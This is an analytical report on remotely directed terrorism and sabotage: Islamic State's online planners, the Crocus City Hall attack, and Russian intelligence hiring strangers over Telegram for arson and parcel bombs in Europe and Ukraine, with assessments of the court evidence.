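Mueller judged the plots mainly by their damage, while Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman gave more weight to the resources they needed and the publicity they brought. A group that spends little besides a planner's time can tolerate nine failures in ten. But the method used up more than Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman suggested, because airstrikes had killed four of the most influential planners by early 2017, and those men were hard to replace. Mueller was right about the recruits' competence and about how little control planners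 had over them. "Critical innovation" fairly describes how the plots started but exaggerates what they achieved.

Outside the West, the record may be different. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* agreed in 2018 that remotely planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than attacks by returning fighters. But it treated attacks in Southeast Asia as a possible warning of what was to come.

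### Why plots failed

Informants did the most to stop the American plots. In five of Mueller's seven cases, the plotter was in touch with at least one FBI informant or undercover agent as well as with a planner. The remote method had removed many of the earlier chances to catch a plotter. Jim Baker, a former FBI general counsel, told Pereira that an al-Qaeda recruit had to find an operative, travel to a camp, train and come home, and that the authorities could notice him at each step. Islamic State's recruits could skip those steps. But planner and recruit still had to find each other, usually on open social media, where the FBI was looking for the same people. An agent could then offer to meet the recruit in person, which the planner in Syria could not do.

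Encryption did not protect plotters from an accomplice who was reading the messages on his own phone, or from worried relatives and acquaintances who called the police. Tips from private individuals or companies helped the authorities identify at least 30 of the 181 American supporters in Pereira's data, and in Sullivan's case his father made the call.

Agencies rarely explain how they learned of a plot, so it is hard to say how many plots failed because messages were intercepted. Indian police used wiretaps against the Hyderabad cell. In Massachusetts, Usaamah Rahim came under surveillance partly because of his contact with Hussain. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman accepted that directing a cell online exposed it to interception even with better encryption. However, the FBI never managed to read Simpson's messages. Dass names interception and the recruits' inexperience as likely reasons for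 the high failure rate, but he doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

Recruits' lack of skill was clearest when they had to make a weapon. The Hyderabad plotters followed their handler's instructional video but could not produce an explosive, and Khaled Khayat in Sydney failed with poison gas despite expert help by message. Recruits' personal difficulties also mattered. Lutchman had spent most of the previous ten years in prison, had a history of mental illness and suicide attempts, and begged outside the restaurant he planned to attack, whose owner had repeatedly chased him away. Al-Sudani saw only Lutchman's messages, and a planner who met him in person might have looked for somebody else.

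Simple weapons belong on this list only in the sense that they made attacks more likely to happen. Anyone can get a knife without alerting the authorities, and a driver needs no instruction. But attacks with simple weapons killed fewer people in most cases, and the attacker at Würzburg killed nobody.

Plots that failed because the recruit lost their nerve are the most likely to be missing from the records. Sarah Hervouët and Khaled Khayat both backed out of a plan at a late stage, and the public knows about them only because police caught them after they had moved on to other plots. Planners also lost control of recruits who were too eager. Rahim did not want to wait to attack the victim he had agreed on with Hussain, so he decided to attack police officers instead.

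### The decline after 2016

The number of remotely planned plots fell sharply after 2016. Dass attributes the decline to airstrikes, which killed most of the key planners between 2015 and 2017, and to Islamic State's loss of most of its territory in the Middle East by about 2018.

The American figures fit the first explanation well. Hussain was in contact with plotters in five of the six American plots of 2015, and he died that August. Al-Sudani, who planned the sixth, died the following April. Mueller found only one American plot with a remote planner in 2016, Jalloh's, and al-Sudani had started it. Islamic State still held Raqqa and Mosul throughout 2016, so the loss of its main cities can't explain the American drop. In France, plotting peaked later, under Kassim, who was still alive. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that each planner's work depended heavily on his own language,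 contacts and reputation. The FBI was arresting Islamic State supporters in large numbers at the same time, which could also have reduced the number of American plots.

The effect of lost territory and prestige is harder to show. Dass points out that planners did not need territory to send messages. He suggests that defeat may have made the group less attractive to potential recruits and left its members too busy surviving to plan attacks abroad. But jihadists in Europe plotted more attacks in 2018, counting those that police foiled, than in any year before 2015. If lost prestige had been decisive, sympathisers who had no planner should have lost interest too, so the group seems to have been shorter of planners than of recruits. The loss of territory and the killing of planners also overlap as explanations, because a planner who has to flee a city is easier to kill and harder to replace.

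### Khorasan Province and the Crocus City Hall attack

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman had predicted that planners would emerge outside Syria and Iraq as the group lost territory there. Several did emerge around Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's branch in Afghanistan. Some were already experienced, such as Abu Fatima, who had helped to guide the Stockholm attacker. He sent instructions over Telegram to four Tajiks whom German police arrested in April 2020 for plotting against American and NATO bases. In general, though, Dass sees a looser practice than before, in which scattered recruiters and sympathisers urge others to attack, often without planning the attacks themselves.

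Plots that relied purely on remote contact continued to do poorly. Turkish police arrested two Central Asians in December 2022 over a plan to attack New Year celebrations in Istanbul, allegedly on instructions from Afghanistan. A year later, the authorities in Kyrgyzstan stopped two 16-year-olds and found correspondence with recruiters on their phones. The branch's two deadliest attacks in Iran were not virtually planned by Zammit's definition, because both reportedly involved training in Afghanistan. According to Iranian reports, one of the suicide bombers who killed about 100 people in Kerman in January 2024 first made contact through Telegram but then trained at a camp there. The man who attacked the Shah Cheragh shrine in 2023 had reportedly trained in Afghanistan for three months.

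On 22 March 2024 four citizens of Tajikistan opened fire on the audience at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow, and set the building on fire. At least 150 people died, according to Meduza's *Punishing the Crocus perpetrators* (2026). Islamic State claimed the attack, and American prosecutors attribute it to the group's Khorasan Province. Russian officials have also accused Ukraine of involvement, which Ukraine denies.

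The attack drew attention to remote recruitment because one of the gunmen, in a video of his questioning that appeared online, said an online preacher had contacted him on Telegram and offered him money to carry it out. If true, this was a marked change from the earlier recruits, none of whom is known to have asked for a fee. But the only direct evidence is his statement under interrogation, and the four men later appeared in court with visible injuries. He also had a reason to present himself as a hired man rather than a believer. The Moscow Times reported that another gunman told the court he had "carried out Jihad". A gunman could have been motivated by both money and belief.

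There is better evidence that somebody guided the attackers from a distance. In September 2026 a federal court in Virginia sentenced Mohammad Sharifullah, an Afghan member of Khorasan Province, to 20 years in prison. He had passed on instructions for using Kalashnikov-style rifles and other weapons and stayed in contact with the gunmen throughout the attack, according to the US Justice Department, as reported in The Insider's *U.S. sentences militant who instructed terrorists in Moscow's 2024 Crocus City Hall* (2026). It is less clear who was in charge. Reports from 2024 named contacts called "Abdullo", "Muhammad" and "Sayfullo", and described Sayfullo as the attack's main architect.

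The gunmen also had a lot of help on the ground. A Russian military court convicted 15 other people alongside them in March 2026. Eleven received life sentences, accused of acts ranging from transporting weapons and ammunition to giving the gunmen money. Of the other four, two allegedly supplied the gunmen with a car and one allegedly rented them an apartment, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia jails for life four Tajik gunmen, 11 others* (2026). Dass adds that the gunmen were believed to have links to a wider network in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where raids uncovered explosives and other weapons.

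The trial took place behind closed doors, which seriously weakens this evidence because outsiders cannot check what each accomplice knew or did. The verdict is also under appeal. In November 2026 the court forwarded the complaints to a higher court, according to the Moscow news channel Moskva 24 (2026), citing the state agency TASS. Even if only some of the convictions are sound, Crocus was very different from Lutchman's plot. Lutchman had a planner, but his three accomplices were false, whereas the Crocus gunmen had a remote adviser and, it seems, real people who brought them rifles, money and transport. Dass concludes that without this kind of physical support, remote planning often fails to produce a large attack.

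American intelligence detected even this plot and warned Russia beforehand, as it had warned Iran before the Kerman attack. It is not publicly known whether intercepted messages revealed either plot.

### Attacks since Crocus

Jihadist violence in Europe was rising again by then. The Jihadist Terrorism in Europe Database lists 15 attacks between October 2023 and December 2024, up from three in the previous 15 months. This roughly fits the forecast in *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, where Hegghammer (2016) expected the number of plots to rise and fall over ten years. He also expected each peak to be higher than the last, partly because secretive groups would keep their freedom to operate online.

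Islamic State-related plots involving minors have become notably more frequent since 2022, according to research reviewed in *Generation Jihad* (Hacker, 2025). In Germany, suspects aged 18 or under planned half of the plots that the authorities thwarted. Some teenagers had a remote planner. In 2021, for example, an alleged explosives expert in Iraq known as "Abu Harb" sent instructions and advice on targets to at least one of two 16-year-olds in Germany. But analysts mostly link the rise in plots involving minors to changes in online propaganda and in society, so it is weak evidence that remote planning has recovered.

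Islamic State has put more effort into general calls for attacks. In January 2024 its spokesman urged supporters in the West to attack Jews and Christians, and to attack easy civilian targets before military ones. On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, the deadliest jihadist attack in a Western country since 2017. They used legally owned guns and had displayed Islamic State flags on their car. The group said it had inspired them but did not claim to have given them orders. Australian police said they had found no evidence that anyone else directed the attack, or that the men had trained during the month they spent in the Philippines shortly beforehand.

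## How Russian services came to hire strangers for sabotage in Europe, 2022 to 2024

Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, used to send its own officers to attack targets in Europe. In *Inside Russia's Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe*, a New Yorker article based on case files and interviews, Yaffa attributes two explosions at Czech ammunition depots in 2014 to officers of the GRU's Unit 29155, and says two of the unit's colonels poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018. He describes how the GRU came to rely on people it had never trained. A European intelligence official told him the method closely resembled Islamic State's. The main difference is that most of the people who worked for Russia wanted money.

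### Expulsions, Wagner recruiters and criminals

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European countries expelled about 600 Russian diplomats, most of them intelligence officers. The European Union also began requiring visas for holders of Russian diplomatic passports, which made short missions harder for officers. Moscow meanwhile wanted more from its services, because it regards Europe, which arms and funds Ukraine, as the rear of the war. A former Polish counterintelligence officer told Yaffa that the services had more tasks and fewer people to do them.

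The expulsions explain the growth of the hiring better than its start. According to VSquare, Latvian authorities traced a network of local recruits whose jobs for Russian services included burning a building in Kyiv, a fire ordered a month before the invasion. Apparently in the same case, a Latvian court convicted young men of espionage in January 2024 and found that they had worked for the GRU. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) reports that, according to case materials, their recruiters found them on Telegram. So the GRU was already trying out amateurs while most of its officers were still in their embassies.

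By late 2022, European officials were noticing offers of odd jobs in Telegram groups, and Polish services began to call the people who took the jobs "single-use agents". *Crossing NATO Lines* (Flis, Gielewska and colleagues) reports that the GRU set up a Special Tasks Department about a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and that the department absorbed Unit 29155. Western intelligence officials believe this department runs the hiring.

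Some of the recruiters came from Wagner, a mercenary company that the Russian state funded and then took under its direct control after a failed mutiny in June 2023. The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the sentencing remarks in a London arson case, lists searching for possible agents in Europe among Wagner's new roles. Unnamed Western officials told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Wagner recruiters who had once signed up men from poor Russian regions were now looking for Europeans short of money, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe*. Ukrainska Pravda's *FT* (2026), which summarizes the same report, adds that the GRU typically keeps at least two layers of people between itself and an agent. Outsiders cannot check the officials' claims about the GRU's internal arrangements, but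 messages in the London case support their claims about Wagner.

Russian services also found recruiters among criminals. A Latvian security officer told Yaffa that criminals are easy for the GRU to reach and manipulate because they want to stay out of prison. *The Ex-Taxi Driver at the Center of Russia’s Shadow War* (Schwirtz and Goldman, 2026) describes a criminal network centred on Aleksei Kolosovsky. European officials blame the network for several plots, including an arson attack outside Warsaw in 2024.

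Moscow denies involvement. When Reuters asked about the explosive parcels of July 2024, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov suggested the story might be fake news or "blind Russophobia". Senior American officials had already complained to their Russian counterparts in private. According to a European official, the Russians replied that they did not know what the Americans were talking about.

### From stickers to arson

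Most of the early Telegram offers targeted Russian speakers abroad and promised cryptocurrency for simple work. Jan Pad'ourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, says recruiters look for known criminals or people in personal difficulty and give them a simple task first (Sahuquillo (2026), in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*).

Tasks became more serious over time for a group that Polish police uncovered around Lublin in spring 2023. Its members were mostly Ukrainians and Belarusians, and some began by putting up flyers and stickers against NATO and Polish support for Ukraine. Members later earned money by placing cameras along railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. Their handler, "Andrei" on Telegram, then offered $10,000 to anyone who could derail a train, but police arrested the group before anyone did. A Latvian recruit, who had gone on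 Telegram to buy marijuana, painted graffiti at a NATO centre in Estonia and then photographed a Latvian airbase, where he dropped a sheet of paper with his handler's instructions on it.

A reporter from the Belgian broadcaster VRT experienced the first stage himself. He joined a pro-Russian hacking group on Telegram and was interviewed several times over some months. The group then asked him to put up ten stickers in central Brussels for the equivalent of $50 in its own cryptocurrency. A bot soon began posting further tasks that any of the group's 8,500 members could claim, such as gathering information on people and news organisations. *Playing With Fire*, by the EBU Investigative Journalism Network, describes the case but doesn't establish that a Russian service ran the group.

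Some recruits were asked to carry out serious attacks from the start. RFE/RL reports that Serhiy S., a 51-year-old Ukrainian refugee in Poland, admitted agreeing online to commit arson for someone he could not identify, though he denied the charges against him. He was offered $4,000 to burn a paint factory in Wrocław, close to a depot holding 56 million litres of fuel. He did not carry out the arson, but a Polish court sentenced him to eight years in prison in February 2025.

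Handlers usually want video of the completed attack. In 2026 reporters from the independent outlet Vot Tak posed as job seekers on Telegram, and recruiters sent them price lists for arson and asked for video reports as proof. The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries* reports offers of $1,500 for an attack on a NATO vehicle in Lithuania and $3,000 for one on the office of a Ukrainian organisation in Latvia. Video also lets handlers judge the quality of the work, and some have cut the fee after seeing it.

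Pay varies widely. A researcher at RUSI described "almost a pricing menu", which fits the range in the title of RUSI's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026). Three men who left coffins draped in French flags near the Eiffel Tower in June 2024 said they had received several hundred euros. In Estonia, prosecutors said that the people who smashed the windows of a minister's car and a journalist's car had been offered €10,000, and the court found that the attackers had links to people acting for the GRU. Many of these figures are offers. Much less is known about what recruits received, but in the best-documented cases it was less than they had been promised.

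### OCCRP's test of a recruiting account

In July 2024 OCCRP and its media partners tested one recruiter. An account called "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot" in Russian) had advertised at least eight times in a year on Grey Zone, a Wagner-linked Telegram channel with about 550,000 subscribers. The reporters invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who wanted extra income, and gave him a social media profile and a fake identity document.

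Ivanov entered his language and country in an automated menu, and then a seemingly real person took over. The recruiter was sorry that Ivanov was alone, because a group could do more. He asked for proof of identity and about military experience, and quickly moved on to crimes. He offered $10,000 each for destroying a major piece of military equipment and for a murder. First, he wanted Ivanov to practise arson and send a video. He promised payment only after a mission. When Ivanov asked for an address to attack, the recruiter told him to suggest his own targets.

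In the test, the recruiter gave Ivanov no money, equipment or target, so Ivanov would have had to do nearly everything himself. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security institute, called this kind of mass recruitment "trash fishing" because it seldom succeeds but costs almost nothing.

The test was weak evidence of Russian state involvement when OCCRP published it. Nobody had yet linked the account to an attack. The reporters ended the conversation before any task or payment, so they did not learn whether the recruiter would have kept his promises. They showed the chat to five security agencies, and four said it closely resembled known cases of Kremlin recruitment. But the resemblance did not identify the recruiter, and a German security source said that long chains of middlemen made it hard to tell which Russian service was behind such offers. The London arson case later linked Privet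 Bot to a fire that had been set four months before the test.

### The warehouse in Leyton

On the night of 20 March 2024, three men drove to an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, and set fire to a warehouse. Two companies there shipped goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment. A lorry driver tried to put the fire out, and residents had to leave flats a few metres away. Sixty firefighters fought the fire. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to about £1.3 million.

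The sentencing remarks, the most detailed of three accounts, largely establish that Dylan Earl, the 20-year-old who organised the fire from Leicestershire, approached Wagner himself about nine months before the fire. He made contact on 23 June 2023 by joining a Wagner chat on Telegram that had 47 other members. He was soon in touch with two profiles, Privet Bot and "Lucky Strike", and an offer of money for "missions" followed. The BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* also reports that Earl contacted Wagner. *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*, published by the barristers' chambers 6KBW, instead states that Wagner recruited him in March 2024.

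The judge did not accept Earl's claim in court that Wagner had groomed him. Earl was already running a profitable cocaine business, and she found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". She thought his expressions of support for Russia might have been role play. ICCT classes Earl's group among the perpetrators with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, but the judge's view deserves more weight because she had seen the messages and heard the trial.

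Earl never went to the warehouse. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in Croydon who worked at Gatwick airport and needed money for ketamine. Reeves brought in Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah invited Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who was 19 and effectively homeless. Asmena found a driver through his mother. Rose lit the fire while Mensah livestreamed it to Earl. There were three people between Privet Bot and Rose, and most of them had found the next man through friendship, not Telegram.

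Only Earl knew who the fire was for. Reeves said he had been told online that the target was a "bad person", and he learned about Wagner afterwards. The prosecution accepted that Mensah, Rose and Asmena did not know the purpose either. All of them knew they were committing arson, but the driver, whom the jury acquitted, apparently did not know about it.

The judge still treated the terrorist connection as making the three men's crime more serious. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case for someone else without knowing that it holds medicine for a seriously ill patient. The burglar takes that risk when he accepts the job, but the extra harm counts less against him because he did not know about the medicine.

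The people who had ordered the fire criticised its clumsy execution and apparently refused to pay the full fee. The BBC reports that Earl had acted early, without his handler's approval, and received less than the promised £9,000. Earl told a psychiatrist that he got €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves expected £8,000, and Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000. These sums are hard to reconcile, and they come mostly from the offenders. Mensah began chasing Earl for the money soon after the fire, but there is no evidence that he ever received it.

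Privet Bot told Earl he must get the next fire approved in advance. The new targets were a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair belonging to Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian critic of President Putin. Earl and Reeves also discussed kidnapping him. By this time there was a lot of bluffing among the people involved. Earl exaggerated his contacts to his handlers, who saw through some of it. Reeves said he was only misleading Earl in the hope of getting paid for Leyton, and the judge accepted that this might be partly true. Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from Earl, agreed to arrange the Mayfair attack for £25,000, but later told police he only wanted a refund for poor-quality drugs. Even so, the judge concluded that an attack would very likely have gone ahead if police had not arrested Earl.

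Local officers investigated the Leyton fire as an ordinary one until they learned of the handlers' next attack, which burned another of the company's warehouses, near Madrid, ten days later. Counter-terrorism detectives then took over, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. Cameras had recorded Mensah and Rose at the scene in Leyton, and Rose had dropped a large knife. Police arrested Earl on 10 April and found his exchanges with Wagner among more than 5,700 instant messages on his phone. They arrested Reeves and Mensah within ten days, and Rose and Asmena in August.

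In October 2025 Earl received 17 years in custody and six more on licence. Reeves received 12 years in custody, Mensah nine, Rose almost nine and Asmena seven, each with a year on licence. Evans received nine years in custody for drug dealing and for failing to tell police what he knew.

Court findings support the link to the Russian state more firmly here than in the Vilnius, Warsaw or parcel cases. The judge found that Wagner commissioned the fire, and the Crown Prosecution Service calls Wagner "intimately connected to the Russian state". Earl pleaded guilty to preparing the Mayfair attacks for a foreign power, and Reeves to agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service. However, the judge did not identify the person behind Privet Bot or name a GRU officer in the sentencing remarks.

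### The IKEA fire in Vilnius

Daniil Bardadim, a 17-year-old Ukrainian, planted a timed incendiary device in an IKEA store in Vilnius on 8 May 2024. It went off early the next morning. Sprinklers and firefighters quickly stopped the fire, which caused a little under €500,000 of damage. The Insider reports that a Lithuanian prosecutor said more than ten employees were in the building.

Bardadim got the job through Serhiy Chaliy, a 31-year-old who owned the petrol station in Kherson where Bardadim had worked. Chaliy traded fuel under the Russian occupation and, Bardadim had heard, dealt in stolen cars. That March, partly to avoid military service, Bardadim had left Ukraine for Poland with Oleksandr, a friend who had also worked at the station. Chaliy invited them to Warsaw, advanced them money for food and lodging, and sent Bardadim to Romania to fetch a BMW. He then offered them work over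 a meal at McDonald's. According to prosecutors, the promised reward for attacking shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia was €10,000 and the BMW (ABC News' *Lithuania says Russian military intelligence was behind an arson attack*).

From then on, a stranger using the name "Q" gave Bardadim most of his instructions over a messaging app. Q first asked only for photographs and video of the IKEA store. On the second trip, Q sent a shopping list and directions for building the device, and checked the work from photographs. Bardadim could buy some of the materials locally, but somebody had to leave a car and parts for him in Warsaw and two phones in a luggage locker at Vilnius station.

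Q had less control over Bardadim than the photographs suggested. Bardadim told investigators that he had begun to guess the purpose and bought half the fuel because he "wanted the damage to be smaller". Q insisted that he wear a motorcycle helmet inside the store, but Bardadim thought it would look ridiculous, so he sent Q a picture of a helmet from the internet and went without one. He also left one device instead of two, and did not answer when somebody later wrote to ask why. Bardadim got the BMW but not the large sum he had been promised. He and Oleksandr could not afford a hostel, so they slept in the car.

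The plan failed because an unwitting recruit raised concerns. In April an old acquaintance from Kharkiv, who called himself Daniil Gromov, had asked a Ukrainian woman in Vilnius, whom Yaffa calls Anna, to collect a package for a friend. The "friend" wrote to her on Telegram as "Warrior2Alpha", with a Russian flag and weapons among his profile pictures. She became uneasy and told her sister. The sister knew a man who had worked in law enforcement, and he promised to alert the Lithuanian authorities. Police found detonators in the package, replaced them with harmless objects and added a tracker. Anna put the package back in a station locker. Bardadim collected it on 13 May, and police arrested him on a bus to Riga, where he was to attack a target he did not yet know.

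He pleaded guilty, and in November 2025 a Vilnius court sentenced him to three years and four months for a terrorist act and related offences. Prosecutors had asked for four years, according to Newsday. In March 2025 they had blamed the GRU for the arson (ANSA's *Lithuania says Russian intelligence behind Ikea store arson* (2025)).

Reports disagree on whether the court found that Bardadim had acted for Russian security services. Euronews (2025) reports that it did, but LRT's *Man sentenced in Lithuania over attack on behalf of Russian intelligence* (2025) and Ghana News Agency's *Prison sentence for arson attack on Lithuanian Ikea furniture store* (2025) attribute the claim to prosecutors. The trial was closed to the public, and the investigation into the organisers was still open when the court gave its verdict. It is safer to say that the court confirmed who set the fire and that it was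 terrorism, while the public case for the GRU's role rests on prosecutors' claims.

### The Marywilska fire in Warsaw

On 12 May 2024, three days after the IKEA fire, a fire destroyed the Marywilska shopping centre in Warsaw, which held more than 1,000 shops and stalls. Many of the traders were originally from Vietnam. Two-thirds of the building was burning when firefighters arrived 11 minutes after the alarm.

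Q had told Bardadim to be there at four in the morning and film. Bardadim fell asleep on the bus, missed his stop and arrived when the building had nearly burned down. He told Oleksandr that he had recorded the fire but not set it, but Flis and colleagues name him as the arsonist in both Vilnius and Warsaw. He had an obvious reason to deny it, though he had readily confessed to the IKEA fire. The surveillance footage burned with the building. Yaffa treats the question of who lit the fire as open, which seems right on the evidence made public so far.

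After Bardadim's arrest, Chaliy paid a taxi owner, Pavlo Tkachuk, to drive him out of Poland. Tkachuk later said that on the way Chaliy denied setting the Marywilska fire but said he knew who had organised it, and telephoned a man called Dmitry about the mall's security cameras. Chaliy also called "Uncle Sasha", whom Polish and Lithuanian officials believe to be Oleksandr Varivoda, a Ukrainian living in the Russian city of Krasnodar. Polish investigators think Varivoda was Q. A Ukrainian court had convicted him in his absence of stealing at least 170 vehicles in occupied Kherson and passing many of them to Russian officers and occupation officials.

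These connections run from the arsonist in Vilnius to a man who did business with the occupation authorities, which makes a Russian role plausible, but they do not show who in the GRU, if anyone, gave Varivoda an order. A Lithuanian prosecutor said the perpetrators and intermediaries in the IKEA case were also linked to crimes in Poland (The Moscow Times' *Lithuania Blames Russian Military Intelligence for IKEA Arson Attack* (2025)). The Polish government publicly blamed Russian services in 2025. Chaliy disappeared, and Yaffa reports only one conviction close to the case, that of Tkachuk, who received six months for helping him escape.

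### The parcels of July 2024

On 20 July 2024 a parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport as workers were about to load it onto a DHL cargo plane. It would have burned in the air if a connecting flight had not been late. Another parcel destroyed a lorry trailer at a depot near Warsaw the next day, and a third caught fire in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham on 22 July. Polish security officers intercepted a fourth. Polish prosecutors described the fires as test runs for sabotage against flights to the United States and Canada.

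The contents had been in transit for nearly a month. Flis and colleagues trace them back to Narva, on Estonia's border with Russia, where somebody posted a package to Riga on 24 June. It is not known whether the explosives were already inside. The first people who moved it knew each other from the Soviet navy. Aleksandr Miroshnikov, a former submarine commander, wanted somebody in Latvia to take some massage pillows to relatives in Vilnius. His request went through another former sailor to Andrei Baburov, a businessman in St Petersburg. Baburov asked his godson's father, Vasilijs Kovacs, a Ukrainian in Latvia, who drove the package to Vilnius with two nephews.

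This is Baburov's account, and parts of it are doubtful. He says the package reached Riga by bus, while investigators say it first came through a parcel locker. Miroshnikov died in early 2025 and can't confirm any of it. Kovacs says he thought he was carrying pillows. He complained about the first trip and initially refused a second. For the second trip, Baburov also needed another old shipmate, a retired helmsman in Riga, and persuaded him by sending a photograph of the two of them in the navy.

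Handlers on Telegram directed the men who took over in Vilnius. Vyacheslav Chebanenko, a Ukrainian with a prison record, divided the contents into four parcels and armed them on the orders of an account called "Jarik Deppa". Aleksandr Šuranovas, a Lithuanian, was supposed to collect and send them, but he could not find the flat. "Jarik" called off the operation and had Chebanenko disarm the parcels, which then travelled through Poland and Moldova and came back to Riga in the luggage hold of a tourist coach. Vladyslav Derkavets, a young Ukrainian, armed them for the second attempt. A handler called "Warrior" had hired him on Telegram, where he had also found his previous job, withdrawing stolen money for strangers. A Polish court had convicted him of money laundering for that work. Šuranovas found the address this time and sent the parcels by DHL and DPD.

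The handlers could hire people online to arm and post the parcels, but they relied on people who trusted each other, and then on ordinary delivery companies, to get the materials across borders. One man's poor sense of direction delayed the operation by about three weeks, a problem that a handler on the spot could have avoided by meeting him in the street.

Flis and colleagues identify "Jarik" as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian whom the FSB sought for smuggling until 2022. It may have stopped looking for him because a Russian service had recruited him. Lithuanian investigators suspect that he was also the "Gromov" who had telephoned Anna. European intelligence sources told Flis and colleagues that someone at GRU headquarters operated the "Warrior" account. If they are right, a GRU employee was writing directly to Derkavets, without the usual intermediaries.

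No court had tested that claim by September 2025, when Flis and colleagues published. Polish and Lithuanian prosecutors blamed the GRU, several suspects were in custody, and Mikhailov was reportedly hiding in Azerbaijan. Latvian security officers had arrested Kovacs, 62, at his house in March 2025, according to VSquare. Investigators from nine countries worked together on the prosecutors' case, but the evidence linking it to GRU headquarters comes from unnamed officials.

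### What handlers told recruits

Handlers adapted their explanations to the people they wanted to recruit. The explanation given to Baburov and Kovacs involved a commander's relatives, and the one given to Anna involved a favour for a friend. Bardadim hinted to Oleksandr that business disputes were the reason for the fires, and Oleksandr may have believed this. In the clearest example, described by ICCT, handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and lied about who lived in the target house. They were appealing to racism as well as greed, though ICCT does not report that anyone accepted.

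Recruiters did not always offer money. In 2025 a reporter posing as a Riga resident contacted a recruiting bot that RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* traces to a GRU-affiliated unit. The person who answered asked him to find and photograph Ukrainian fuel trucks at the port. When he asked about payment, the recruiter swore at him, said love of his homeland should be enough, and ended the conversation.

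## Online recruitment inside Ukraine and Russia, and by Iran, 2022 to 2026

Ukrainian authorities count far more people recruited online by Russian handlers than researchers have found in the rest of Europe. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU, or SBU) told Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, in November 2026 that Russian services had drawn 365 minors into sabotage and terrorism since 2024. Minors made up 26.4 percent of all recruits, which implies a total of nearly 1,400. Russia accuses Ukraine of recruiting Russians in the same way, and European officials accuse Iran of using criminal gangs that hire teenagers.

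### Paid sabotage in Ukraine

Ukraine's official figures on minors differ widely. The Prosecutor General's Office told Radio Svoboda that it had named 45 minors as suspects in recruitment cases since the invasion. Courts had convicted 23 of them, and 22 were still on trial. In February 2026 the same office had counted 240 minors in crimes with a possible Russian link, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian teens are committing acts of betrayal*. The larger count probably includes children who were too young to charge or whose link to Russia prosecutors could not prove.

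ACLED, which records political violence around the world, lists about 400 sabotage incidents in the parts of Ukraine that Russia does not occupy in *Behind the lines* (2025). It attributes about two-thirds of them to local recruits of Russian services. The incidents multiplied from mid-2024. But most of the Ukrainian reports behind these figures repeat police and SSU announcements, so the figures are stronger evidence of the trend than of who gave the orders.

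One of the alleged recruits was a 17-year-old whom the BBC calls Vlad. He posted on Telegram that he was looking for remote work, and a man calling himself Roman replied within half an hour. Roman first sent him to collect a grenade. It was not there, but Roman paid him $30 anyway. Vlad then set fire to a conscription service van. He received about $100 of the $1,500 he had been promised, and Roman said Vlad would get the rest if he planted a bomb in another van, in the western city of Rivne.

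Vlad travelled 500 miles to carry out the attack, but the SSU was watching him and stopped it in July 2025. In the BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country*, he says he doesn't support Russia. He accepts that he could have helped to kill somebody, but adds that "nobody likes conscription officers".

Other recruits did less than their handler wanted. In September 2024 a group of boys in the Chernihiv region set fire to cabinets of railway signalling equipment, filmed the flames and then put them out with water they had brought. Their handler, "Sania", had asked for video stamped with the time and place. The footage proved that the boys had lit the fire without showing that they put it out. One of them, 15-year-old Vitalii, got the equivalent of $23. He then spent more than a year in detention because his family could not raise bail of about $6,000.

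Vitalii's lawyer told Reuters that Sania had posed as a Ukrainian patriot and that the boys could not have known they might be working for Russia. Prosecutors said the boys had received repeated warnings about Russian recruiters. Prosecutors are still investigating who Sania is, so they have made much less progress in establishing Russian involvement than in the case against the boys.

The same is true of many Ukrainian cases. Officials have publicly named Russian intelligence officers they suspect of being handlers, but the BBC could not independently verify that the Russian state was responsible. Russia's embassy in London did not address the evidence. It replied that such practices were "a trademark of the Ukrainian special services".

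Some minors may not have realised that they were spying. In Kharkiv, the SSU arrested two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds who had received map coordinates as part of a "quest game" and taken photographs there. According to *The teens drawn to acts of mayhem*, a Financial Times investigation (Warrell and Miller, 2026), the sites were air defence systems, and Russia used the information for air strikes. The game is a believable cover for the photographs, but less so for the fires that the groups also set.

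### Couriers killed by the bombs they carried

Between the start of February and 11 March 2025, five bombs in Ukraine killed people carrying them. The SSU blames Russian handlers for all five. On 1 February an unemployed 21-year-old walked into a recruitment office in Rivne with a bomb in his backpack. His handlers set it off with a phone call and recorded the explosion. NV's *Russia used and eliminated its own agent in Rivne bombing* (2025) reports that the SSU said he was an unwitting recruit.

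A few days later a 15-year-old schoolboy in the Kharkiv region took a taxi to a National Guard base, posing as a courier. The SSU says his handlers tracked his phone and detonated the package when he arrived, killing him and the soldier it was addressed to. A 28-year-old woman had allegedly made the bomb and left it for him in the entrance to her building.

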